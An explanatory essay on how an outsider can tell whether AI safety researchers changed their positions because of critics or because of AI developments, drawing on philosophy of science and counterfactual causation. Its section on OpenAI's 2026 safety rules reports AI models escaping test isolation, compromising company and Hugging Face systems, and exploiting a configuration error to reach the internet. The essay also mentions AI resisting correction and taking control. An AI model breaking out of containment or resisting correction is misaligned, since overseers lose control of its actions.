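# Did critics or events change AI safety positions? How an observer can tell

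## What is the question, and why does the answer matter?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers publish forecasts, probabilities of catastrophe and policy proposals, and many of them now hold different views than they did ten or twenty years ago. The field has had critics throughout that time, and AI has changed enormously. So when a view shifts, an observer can usually find both a critic who had argued against the old view and an event that counted against it.

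The forecasts behind *AI 2027* are a recent example. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and a few fellow forecasters published this scenario, in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. By the end of that year, they had moved their forecasts later. The change could be a response to a critic who attacked the mathematics of their model in June, or to AI progress during 2025, which on several measures was slower than in the scenario.

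### Terms

A position is a stated view on AI risk that a named person or group holds at a known time. It can be a probability, a forecast date, an argument or a recommended policy. The name and the time matter, because a sentence such as "the field used to expect a sudden leap" leaves open who expected it and when they stopped. Criticism is an argument, on the record, that a position is wrong or badly supported. An AI development is an event in the world that bears on a position, such as the release of a model, a benchmark result or an incident. These are the main ones since 2012:

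- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers turn in large numbers to deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, years earlier than many experts had expected.
- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, a language model, meaning a system that learns to predict text. It can attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples of each in its prompt.
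- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach a mass public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which does well on many professional and academic exams.
- 2025 and 2026: AI companies release agents, systems built on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

Uptake of criticism is easy to confuse with updating. Uptake is changing a position, or giving a reasoned defence of it, because a critic challenged it. Updating is changing a position because of new evidence or a new argument from any source. The word comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person raises or lowers a probability as evidence arrives. A forecaster who changes a predicted date because a critic found an error has done both. One who keeps the date but answers the critic with a good argument has taken up the criticism without updating.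 A forecaster who changes the date after trying a new model, with no critic in mind, has only updated.

### Longino's norms for a community worth trusting

The word "uptake" comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, whose account of scientific knowledge appears in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). The account starts from a gap between data and theories. Data may show that two things occur together, but treating this as evidence that one causes the other requires a background assumption. People with different assumptions can therefore read the same data as evidence for different theories. Scientists mostly do not notice their own assumptions, so Longino looks to people with other points of view to expose them.

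Not every community does this well. Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) lists four conditions, restating those of the 1990 book:

1. The community has publicly recognised forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. There is uptake of criticism. The community "must not merely tolerate dissent"; its beliefs and theories have to change over time in response to the discussion.
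3. The community has public standards by which its members judge theories, and to which critics can appeal to show that their criticism bears on the community's goals. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Members have equal intellectual authority. Consensus must not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenters.

By the 2002 book, the equality in the last condition had become "tempered". Even in 1996, the condition did not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training. *The Deep Sociality of Science*, Thompson's short review of the 1990 book, summarises it as equality among qualified practitioners.

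Uptake of criticism does not require agreement. According to Rolin's *Scientific Community* (2017), an appropriate response to criticism may be a counter-argument or a revision. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) goes further in protecting the person criticized, who does not have to give up an assumption merely because a critic has shown that it lacks firm support. Members of a community must give up an assumption only if it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's goals, values or other assumptions. Otherwise, they must still acknowledge the criticism and give up any excess confidence. In AI safety, such a response could be as small as lowering a probability from 60% to 40% while keeping the same headline view, and an observer could easily miss it.

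The 1996 wording also requires change over time, so a community that rebutted every critic for thirty years but revised nothing would not qualify, even if its rebuttals were good.

Whose response counts also matters. The philosopher Justin Biddle read the uptake condition as requiring individuals to be open to any criticism of any belief. Eigi (2015), in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, replies that Longino meant the condition for communities. If a claim's author will not amend it, somebody else may, and the claim can fail to enter the community's shared knowledge even while its author still believes it. Eigi also notes that a criticised author might retract the claim, amend it, add arguments, take the paper to another journal, or quietly work the reply into the next paper. An observer who watches only the criticised author, and only for a retraction, will undercount uptake.

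### Which criticism calls for an answer

No community can answer every critic. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, finds two principles in Longino's work that conflict when a critic thinks a community's goals are wrong. Under the first, the goals should be open to criticism, and the community should respond to that criticism. Under the second, the community must respond only to criticism that is relevant to its goals, so it doesn't owe this critic an answer.

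Lari's solution is to separate two levels of discussion. In first-level discussion, people take a goal as given and argue about means. For example, an economist who objects that field experiments in poor countries do not generalise accepts that general knowledge is the aim. In meta-level discussion, people argue about the aim itself, so requiring a critic to help the community reach it would be circular. Such criticism is relevant if it appeals to a widely accepted purpose of science in general, such as improving human lives. Relevant criticism deserves a hearing and a reply, whether or not the argument is sound.

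The distinction applies fairly directly to AI safety. A complaint that a forecasting model fits its curve badly is first-level criticism. A complaint that the field should work on surveillance and discrimination today, rather than on hypothetical future systems, is meta-level. On Lari's account, both call for an answer, but the answers will differ. Someone who rejects the project won't be answered by better curve-fitting, but might be by an argument about the division of labour, which Lari thinks is the most promising reply for economists who face this kind of challenge. Not replying is sometimes fair too, because critics should not keep repeating a point that has been adequately answered, and the work of replying should not fall on a few overburdened people.

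Lari's own example is the argument of some feminist economists that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a set of goals. Julie Nelson made this argument in 1995 in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a leading journal, but Lari could find hardly any references to her article in mainstream economics journals. Mainstream authors did state the opposite view, but they offered no counter-arguments, so Lari does not count this as a response. Restating a position after a criticism is therefore not uptake of it. A field can also move in the direction its critics favoured without responding to them. Economics has moved towards more empirical work and more attention to context, as feminist critics closer to the mainstream wanted, though "arguably not in reaction" to those critics.

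### Why attribution matters to an outsider

Most people who need a view on AI risk, such as legislators or students choosing a career, cannot check the technical arguments and have to decide how far to defer to experts. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that citizens in this situation can still make second-order assessments of whether the experts are trustworthy and agree with one another. Anderson's test case is global warming, where the consensus is strong and anyone with an ordinary education and web access can find it. Experts on AI risk agree much less, so an outsider has to rely more on other signs of trustworthiness, such as responsiveness to criticism. Anderson's reason, as quoted by Rolin, is that people who persist in a claim while ignoring relevant counter-arguments are dogmatic, and others have no ground for thinking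 that the claim rests on a rational assessment.

Suppose a field rests on ten assumptions. Events have tested four of them and shown two to be false, and the field promptly dropped both. An outsider learns that its members respond to facts, but has less reason to trust the six untested assumptions. Half of the tested ones failed, and nothing so far suggests that the field can find a bad assumption before an event exposes it. If members had dropped one of the two before the event, because a critic gave them a good argument, the outsider would have some reason to hope that they had also corrected errors among the other six.

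An untested assumption is most likely to survive when everyone in the field shares it. Longino points out that even a community with effective criticism protects such assumptions, because no member is in a position to question them, and may reinforce them by letting them persist. The remedy is openness to outside critics. If a field changes its positions only when events force it to, that remedy is not working, however good the field's forecasts are.

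The question matters most for claims that events would test too late. Some AI safety researchers hold that a system much more capable than people would resist correction and could take control from them. Weaker systems can supply partial evidence, but if the claim is true, the decisive test may be the disaster itself, and a field that waited for it would learn who was wrong too late to act on it. The sceptics' claim that the danger is imaginary also can't be decisively tested until such systems exist. On these claims, people have to rely on argument for much of what they would otherwise learn from events, so an outsider needs to know whether argument changes the minds of the people concerned.

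An outsider who credits critics with changes that events produced will think the field more open to argument than it is, and will defer to it too much on untested claims. One who credits events with changes that critics produced will underestimate how open the field is, and will discount judgements that have survived serious challenge.

### The case for not caring

One can object that this question is only about who gets credit. A field should follow the evidence, and if its forecasts are good, it matters little whether a critic or a new AI model prompted its last revision. Accepting criticism isn't good in itself either, since critics are often wrong, and a field that accepted every eloquent criticism would become less accurate.

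Miriam Solomon's book *Social Empiricism* (2001) comes closest to giving this reply a philosophical foundation, though its subject is science in general. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray 2008) explains that Solomon counts a scientific practice as rational if it leads to empirical success or truth. Individual scientists' motives don't settle whether a practice is rational, since a desire for fame can drive one person to higher standards and another to fraud. On her view, we should evaluate the community, and in particular how well it spreads its effort over the theories that have had some success.

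Rolin and Wray object that even if ambition or deference sometimes helps science, it does not follow that individual scientists should face no constraints on how such things influence them. They prefer the philosopher Michael Williams's comparison with the presumption of innocence in court. A scientist may hold a view without citing evidence until somebody raises an appropriate challenge, and then has a duty to defend or revise it. In a group, only one person needs to take on that duty.

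The reply about credit seems right for claims that events test soon and often. A long record of scored one-year forecasts gives outsiders most of what they need to judge a forecaster, and the history behind each revision adds little. But the reply is much weaker for the claims that make AI safety controversial. Solomon's standard relies on empirical successes, and there are few of those for claims about systems that nobody has built. The standard also treats consensus as appropriate only when one theory has all the successes available in its domain. An outsider who applied it to the long-run claims would have to conclude that consensus was not yet appropriate, and would still have to decide whom to believe.

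The reply also assumes that evidence can move people without anyone arguing about it. John Stuart Mill denied this in *On Liberty* (1859). In a passage quoted in *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi, 2012), he says that people correct their mistakes by discussion and experience, but "Not by experience alone", because discussion has to show how to interpret the experience. For example, one researcher could take GPT-3 as a sign that human-level AI was close, and another could take it as a sign that AI would arrive by small steps. Which reading a person found natural depended partly on arguments already circulating. Some changes of position may therefore have needed both the critic and the event.

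## Did anyone change their mind, or did the field change in some other way?

An observer has to check that somebody changed their mind before crediting a critic or an event with a change. The average view in a field can also shift because people join or leave, because the same people start to stress a different part of what they already believed, or because a funder, an employer or a regulator favours one view.

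### Ngo's list of shifts

Richard Ngo, then new to AI safety, noticed at a 2019 conference on the subject that people gave very different reasons for the same concern. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had founded the field mainly on one of these, the argument that an AI which single-mindedly maximises some goal is dangerous. He added that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons.

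Someone who had been in the field since its early days called this unfair. In his early writing, Yudkowsky already took seriously the worry that humans are unreliable. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Early members of the field also wanted a single AI to control the world, partly because they feared the results of competition between several. So some of the "new" arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly.

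Ngo apologised, explained that he had meant the field as a whole, and listed four changes that he thought had happened over the previous decade:

1. Researchers worried much more about how to make an AI system actually try to do what its developers want, and about training that produces a system with goals of its own.
2. They put less weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, and more on what happens as developers add computing power. More of them expected a slow takeoff, with AI passing from human ability to far beyond it over years.
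3. They saw prosaic alignment, which means making AI safe when developers build it with roughly today's methods, as more important and more tractable.
4. Critics had seriously challenged coherence arguments, which try to show from the logic of consistent choice that an advanced AI would pursue long-term goals without limit.

Only the item on coherence arguments mentions critics, and even there Ngo did not say that anyone had abandoned the arguments in response.

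Ngo suggested three explanations, all of which could be partly true. The founders might have kept their views while new people, drawn in by the original arguments, came to reject them and developed their own. Some founders might have changed their minds significantly. Or readers might have misunderstood the founders, or the founders might have overemphasized some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo had no firm view on how much each explanation mattered, but he would have been surprised if any one of them explained most of each of the four shifts.

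The early member's objection supports the third explanation for only some arguments. It shows that worries about human unreliability and competition are long-standing. But according to the same comment, early members thought a sudden, local "intelligence explosion" highly likely. If most researchers later expected something slower, either people changed their minds or different people were answering.

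Another commenter also thought that the shift was mostly one of emphasis, and attributed it to successes in narrow AI, which had made it more believable that people could build a superintelligent system directly, one component at a time. If an AI needs only five cognitive abilities to take over the world, and not 500, then nobody has to assume that it will improve itself first. Someone who reasons this way can stop mentioning self-improvement without changing their beliefs about it, because their conclusion no longer depends on it. Developments in AI can therefore change what people emphasize even when no one has given up a belief.

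### Do such shifts weaken the case for concern?

Ngo thought newcomers who disagreed with the founders, or founders who changed their minds, would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A commenter replied that any field has some of both, including fields that turn out to be important, so the shifts count against AI safety only if there were more of them than one would expect in an important field. The commenter did not think there were. Ngo answered that he was describing his own surprise. He had found more shifts than he expected, so he had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence in the field had dropped slightly. The commenter accepted this. Ngo had been addressing how much a person should change their view on learning that the field had shifted more than they thought, while the commenter had been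 addressing whether the amount of change was suspicious in itself.

Ngo's post also gives a good reason not to make much of the variety of arguments, using a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher. If a movement against nuclear weapons had existed in the 1930s, before anyone had built one, its members would probably have had a similar jumble of reasons, some of which would look silly now, but they would still have been right to worry.

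An outsider can learn more about whether the field listens to argument from people who changed their minds than from newcomers who never held the old view. A founder who drops an argument gives some evidence that the argument was weak and some evidence that people in the field can correct themselves. Newcomers also give some evidence that the argument was weak, but not much evidence that people in the field can correct themselves.

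Ngo later added a note to the post saying that his views had shifted significantly and that he now saw most of the arguments as parts of one, which he calls the "second species" argument. A commenter had questioned his distinction between two of the arguments. Ngo conceded that they were different types of thing and wrote that "because of that and other issues" he no longer thought that the post separated the arguments properly. This is a small example of someone accepting criticism, and it is on the record only because he replied in public.

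### How newcomers move an average

Composition change is a change in a group's average view that comes from people joining or leaving. Suppose a field has 100 members, of whom 20 hold view X. Then 300 people join, and 180 of them (60%) hold X. Now 200 of the 400 members hold X, so the share has risen from 20% to 50%. An observer who compared surveys from before and after might conclude that existing members had been persuaded of X, although nobody changed their mind.

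Now suppose that 20 of the original members are also persuaded of X by a critic:

| | People | Held X at first | Hold X at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Newcomers | 300 | – | 180 (60%) |
| Whole field | 100, then 400 | 20% | 220 (55%) |

The share has risen by 35 points. To split the rise, weight each group by its size in the final field. The original members make up a quarter of it and moved by 20 points, which contributes 5. The newcomers make up three quarters, and their share is 40 points above the old average, which contributes 30:

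0.25 × (40 − 20) + 0.75 × (60 − 20) = 5 + 30 = 35

The split depends on the order of the calculation, though. If the observer counts the converts before the newcomers, the converts raise the share from 20% to 40% and the newcomers raise it from 40% to 55%, so persuasion accounts for 20 points and recruitment for 15. Both calculations are correct. The 5 points for persuasion in the first calculation are how much lower the final share would be if the critic had persuaded no one, while the 20 points in this one are how much the critic would have raised the share if no one had joined.

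A better guide than either figure to whether the field listens to critics is the share of people the critic could have persuaded who changed their minds. Of the 80 original members who rejected X, 20 did, or a quarter. That is an impressive result, but the average hides most of it because newcomers outnumber the original members three to one. Growth can therefore hide real changes of mind, as well as shift the average in a way that looks like persuasion.

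Departures have the same kind of effect. If 40 of the 80 members who reject X had quit the original field of 100, the share holding X would have risen from 20% to 33% without anyone changing their mind or joining.

It also matters why the newcomers hold X. A critic may have persuaded them before they joined. Longino's uptake condition applies to communities, so a field whose new members side with its critics could meet the condition even if every founder held out. Or the founders might have hired people who already agreed with them about X, in which case neither critics nor events changed anyone's mind. Ngo's version of the newcomer explanation fits the arithmetic less neatly, because his newcomers joined on the strength of the original arguments and disagreed with them afterwards. If they believed the arguments when they joined, they changed their minds too, and a survey taken then would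 have recorded them on the other side.

AI developments can change who joins the field. From about 2020, many machine-learning researchers took up alignment because it was needed to make language models useful, which also made alignment commercially valuable. Most of them did not at first share earlier members' worry about extinction. Language models could therefore lower the average worry among people working on alignment, even if they made every existing member more worried.

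An observer can distinguish persuasion from recruitment by asking the same people the same question twice. Two surveys of different people can't distinguish them unless they also record when each person joined the field and what they believed then. A single round of interviews can show how divided a field is, but not how the division arose. *Big Picture AI Safety*, for example, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven largely accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer found more opposition to traditional views than expected. People may have moved away from those views, sceptics may have joined the field, or the interviewer may have been wrong all along about what people thought.

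The results also depend on who agrees to be interviewed. The interviewer approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but none of them was available. Because the sample was only 17 people, including three or four of them in a second round might show more support for the traditional views even if no one had changed their mind.

### What happens when leading figures die

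The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, scientific fields normally change because their members change, and persuasion matters much less than people think.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to find the small subfields each had worked in. Then they compared what happened in those subfields after the death with what happened in similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived, because a subfield might have been growing or shrinking anyway.

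After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. They were surprised to find that the new work came from outsiders rather than from rivals already in the subfield. These outsiders drew on a different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

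The prospect of challenging a star was apparently enough to deter outsiders, and the stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. A star's surviving collaborators could still slow outsiders' entry, especially if they formed a tight network or had influence over grants and publication.

This is good evidence that a field can change direction without its leaders changing their minds, but weaker evidence for Planck's claim about individuals. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Their own data cover papers and grants, which show what people worked on but not what they believed.

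They also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety differs in several ways. It is much younger, and many newcomers joined while the founders were still alive and arguing. The finding about deterrence may apply better to AI safety. If outsiders avoid challenging a prominent figure, some criticism never gets written down. An observer who finds no published objections to a founder's argument can't assume that everyone agreed with it, and people who publish objections later may have held them well before then.

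### Funding, jobs and reputation

Even when people change what they say, the reason may be unrelated to whether the view is true. A funder who likes one research programme will get more papers that assume it is worthwhile. An AI company that hires safety researchers will tend to choose people who think working at an AI company is a good idea, and staff who come to disagree may leave. Politicians may make a view harder to hold, or suddenly respectable. Some of the people quoted in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the movement had too little independent thought, and some thought it had put others off with weird or extreme views. People in the field who responded to the second complaint could start to sound more moderate without changing their beliefs.

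Events can also change people's views because they are prominent. Daniel Filan, one of the experts interviewed, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, because AlphaGo was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. By the time of his interview, he said, everyone expected it to look like a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake. If so, the release of a new model changed their forecasts partly because it was exciting, whether or not it was good evidence.

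The philosopher Boaz Miller has worked out how an outsider might deal with such causes. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when people who cannot check a claim themselves may infer that it is true from the fact that experts agree on it. His answer is that they may do so when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. This is the reasoning of someone who finds chewed cheese, hears squeaking and sees a hole under the cupboard, and concludes that there is a mouse. To reach that conclusion about a consensus, one has to rule out three rival explanations:

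- **Luck.** The experts are right by accident, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch.
- **Epistemic misfortune.** Something systematically misleads the experts, such as a bias that they all share, and they have little or no chance of noticing it.
- **Non-cognitive motives.** The experts present a united front for some other purpose, and would do so whether or not the view was true.

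Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists disagreed deeply about safe doses but signed a consensus statement. According to the historical work Miller draws on, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts when they share basic concepts and standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

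Miller writes about agreement at one time, but the method works for changes too. Suppose that researchers at AI companies become more optimistic about alignment over two years. Good experimental results could explain this, but so could their salaries, which depend on selling AI. If academics with no stake in the companies and some long-standing critics became equally optimistic over the same period, salaries would no longer explain much. If only company staff became more optimistic, an outsider should not count the shift as evidence that anyone had answered the pessimists.

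Miller also separates belief from acceptance, following the philosopher K. Brad Wray. Accepting a claim means taking it for granted in reasoning and action, which a person can choose to do without believing it. Miller treats the views of groups as a kind of acceptance, so a group can change its position for practical reasons while all of its members keep the same beliefs. This may be what normally happens in organisations that publish official policies.

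### OpenAI's safety rules in 2026

OpenAI's safety policy changed a great deal between August and November 2026, and the company explained almost every change. Its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It defines levels of dangerous capability, such as "High" and "Critical", and the precautions for each.

- **May.** Before the crisis, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fitted new legal requirements, including a California law on AI transparency and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
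- **July.** During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that were meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **7 August.** In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The reasons it gave were its own test results from the past few days and expert assessments, which meant that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability.
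- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and would revise the Preparedness Framework. It gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as two separate developments that, with rapid progress in its research, had "added urgency".
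- **1 September.** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and cited the rating as the reason for stronger safeguards.
- **28 September.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of a certain type. On the same day, the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
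- **18 November.** OpenAI described a system in which models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said that the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It also said that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

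By its own account, the company changed its rules from August onwards because of AI developments, some of them accidents and some test results. It did not say that a critic had persuaded it. It gave the law as its reason only in the May document.

Some of these steps followed existing policy rather than changing it. The Preparedness Framework existed so that OpenAI would know what to do when a model became this capable, and the company presented the August controls on Astra as an application of it. But the 18 August announcement went further. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered all training and testing in which models used tools. It then began requiring monitoring for all such work with models above a certain capability. This was a new position, because the old rules would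 have allowed the work to continue unmonitored.

Reporters attributed OpenAI's decisions to different causes. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the breach in its headline, but its summary attributes the rewrite to Astra's approach to a critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the August pause in the context of researchers' worries across the industry and a voluntary federal review that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had to navigate. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the September delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers, and noted that it came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If the researchers' objections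 were decisive, then critics did change OpenAI's plans, but those critics were employees arguing from the company's own tests.

Regulators and outside reviewers were also involved. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra. By November, California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards. EconoTimes reported the lawsuit on the day OpenAI published its new system of reviews. The lawsuit can't have caused safeguards that were already running, but a company that expects to be sued has a reason to build them early.

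Miller's non-cognitive motives are hard to rule out here. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting its changes as a prompt response to evidence, whatever its actual reasons for making them. It also used the incident to argue for rules that would bind its competitors, writing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its investigations showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards.

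The expense and delay OpenAI accepted are evidence that the changes were not only for show. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the pauses delayed its most valuable products. But its leaders could have accepted both either because they had changed their minds about the danger or because they feared lawsuits or new laws if they appeared to ignore it.

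An observer also can't tell from the announcements whether any individual changed their mind. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra may have wanted stricter rules for years, and the executives who agreed to the delay may still have thought the old rules were good enough. In that case, the company's position changed because the incidents gave one group of employees more influence over another, possibly without anyone's beliefs changing between July and November.

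## What would it mean for criticism, rather than events, to have caused a change?

Once an observer has shown that somebody changed their mind, they can test whether a critic caused it by asking whether the change would have happened without the criticism. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well when only one thing could have changed the person's mind. In AI safety there were usually two, a critic and an event, and the test can then give credit to neither or full credit to both.

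### What the test asks

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause partly by the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume never developed this idea. It became popular only in the 1970s, after philosophers had worked out when a claim about what would have happened is true. They compare ways the world could have gone. For example, "If the critic had stayed silent, the forecaster would have kept the old date" is true if the forecaster keeps the date in the worlds most like ours apart from the critic's silence. David Lewis built the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973.

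To apply the test, an observer should imagine the criticism gone and everything before it unchanged. Suppose that a disappointing new model leads a critic to attack a forecast, and also leads the forecaster to revise it. Without the criticism, the model is still disappointing and the forecaster still revises. The critic looks like the cause if the observer instead reasons that, had the critic not written, the model must have been better, and so the forecaster would have kept the old date. Lewis called such reasoning backtracking and excluded it.

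The observer also has to decide what would have taken the criticism's place. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would still have fallen ill if she had paid for the cake. Jonathan Schaffer and some other philosophers therefore treat a causal claim as a comparison with four parts, in which one thing rather than another caused one result rather than another. A scathing public essay might have caused a forecaster's revision compared with silence, but not compared with a polite email making the same argument, if it was the argument that changed the forecaster's mind rather than the tone or publicity.

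People's responses to arguments aren't fully predictable, so the test also has to allow for chance. In Lewis's version, one event causes another if the second would have been much less likely without the first. A critic who raises the chance of a revision from 10% to 60% can be a cause of the revision, even though it might have happened anyway.

### Overdetermination

Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, concedes that the simplest but-for test fails when two potential causes are both present and either alone would have been enough, because the effect then depends on neither. If nothing singles out one of them as the cause, Lewis calls the case overdetermination.

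Suppose a forecaster's model predicts human-level AI by 2029. On the same day, a critic proves that the model counts the same speed-up twice, and a benchmark result comes out far below what the model predicted. The forecaster reads both that evening and drops the model, though either would have been enough. The forecaster would still have dropped it if either one had been missing, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though something clearly caused the change.

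Lewis thought it unclear whether both of the tied causes count as causes or neither does, though he allowed that the two together are a cause. This hardly matters to an outsider who wants to know whether the forecaster listens to argument. The forecaster does, since the criticism was enough by itself to cause the change.

### Preemption

In other cases, two potential causes are present but only one produces the effect. Lewis calls this preemption. In his standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

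Suppose a critic persuades a researcher in March to abandon the claim that AI will improve suddenly. In May, a company releases a model whose abilities would have persuaded the researcher to abandon it if the critic had not already done so. By the but-for test, the critic did not cause the view the researcher holds in June, because the researcher would have held it by then anyway.

Several philosophers and computer scientists, including Christopher Hitchcock, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, handle such cases by writing down what depends on what. Each letter below is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

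- C: the critic publishes. M: the company releases the model.
- A = C. The argument persuades the researcher if the critic publishes it.
- B = M and not A. The model persuades the researcher only if the argument has not already done so.
- D = A or B. The researcher drops the claim if either has been persuasive.

In fact C and M are both 1, so A is 1, B is 0 and D is 1. Setting C to 0 makes A 0 and B 1, so D stays at 1 and the but-for test fails. The remedy is to remove the criticism while holding B at its actual value of 0, meaning that the model still does not persuade the researcher. D is then 0, so the criticism caused the change. The model did not cause it, because the researcher still drops the claim if A is held at 1 and M is set to 0. Hitchcock extends the method to overdetermined cases by letting the observer also hold the rival cause at a value it did not actually have, so that both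 causes count.

Sometimes a backup cause never takes effect because another cause acts first. The encyclopedia describes two assassins, one of whom lowers his gun when he sees the other fire. Similarly, a second critic might put away a half-written essay after seeing the first critic publish a similar one. If the first critic had been silent, the second would have published, and the researcher would have changed position anyway. This possibility matters to an observer who wants to know whether this particular critic made a difference, but not to one who wants to know whether the field responds to criticism, because criticism caused the change either way.

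Lewis was most impressed by cases in which both causes run to completion. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis built his later theory on this difference. In that theory, one event influences another if changes in how, when and whether the first happens would change how, when and whether the second happens.

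One way to tell whether criticism or an event changed someone's position is to ask what the person would have done if either had been different. Suppose an essay and a benchmark result both appear on the day a forecaster moves a date from 2028 to 2032. Would the forecaster have chosen a later date if the essay had argued for 2040? Would the forecaster have stayed at 2028 if the benchmark result had been higher? A person who always follows the benchmark when the two conflict is responding to the benchmark, even when the two agree.

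Influence has problems as a definition of causation. According to the encyclopedia, the sergeant has some influence too, since the soldiers would have obeyed a different order from him if he had shouted it before the major spoke. Lewis has to say that this alternative is too remote to count. *Causation, influence, and effluence* argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Goh (2020) argues that the theory also fails to account properly for degrees of causation, so an observer can't use it to divide credit between a critic and an event.

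### Hastening

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later. L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 that an event counts as a cause if, without it, the effect would not have happened or would have happened later. Lewis illustrates why lateness matters with the outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually even if he had not been hanged. Nobody concludes from this that the hanging did not cause his death.

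Suppose a research group expects sudden takeoff until a critic persuades its members in 2019 that takeoff will be gradual. Without the critic, they would have changed their minds in 2023 because of language models. By the but-for test, the critic made a difference to the group's views in 2021 but not in 2024, so the test has to specify a date. The critic's contribution was to change the group's view four years earlier.

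Whether the four years matter depends on what the group did during them. If it published nothing on the subject, the critic achieved very little. If it based its research projects or its advice to a government on the assumption of gradual takeoff, the critic may have achieved a lot. If a disaster would otherwise have changed the group's mind, the whole value of the criticism lies in bringing the change forward. For example, a critic who persuades a company to fix its containment a month before a model would have escaped only hastens a change that the escape would have forced, but doing so prevents the escape.

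The same change of mind is often a case of both preemption and hastening, but an observer can draw a different conclusion from each. In the March and May example, the critic caused the researcher to change position, but only two months sooner than events would have. That an argument changed the researcher's mind is good evidence that the researcher is open to argument. The two months measure how much the critic's work mattered, at least for this one person. An observer who confuses these will either dismiss a responsive researcher because events would soon have changed the researcher's mind anyway, or praise the critic for saving the field from an error that would have lasted only two more months.

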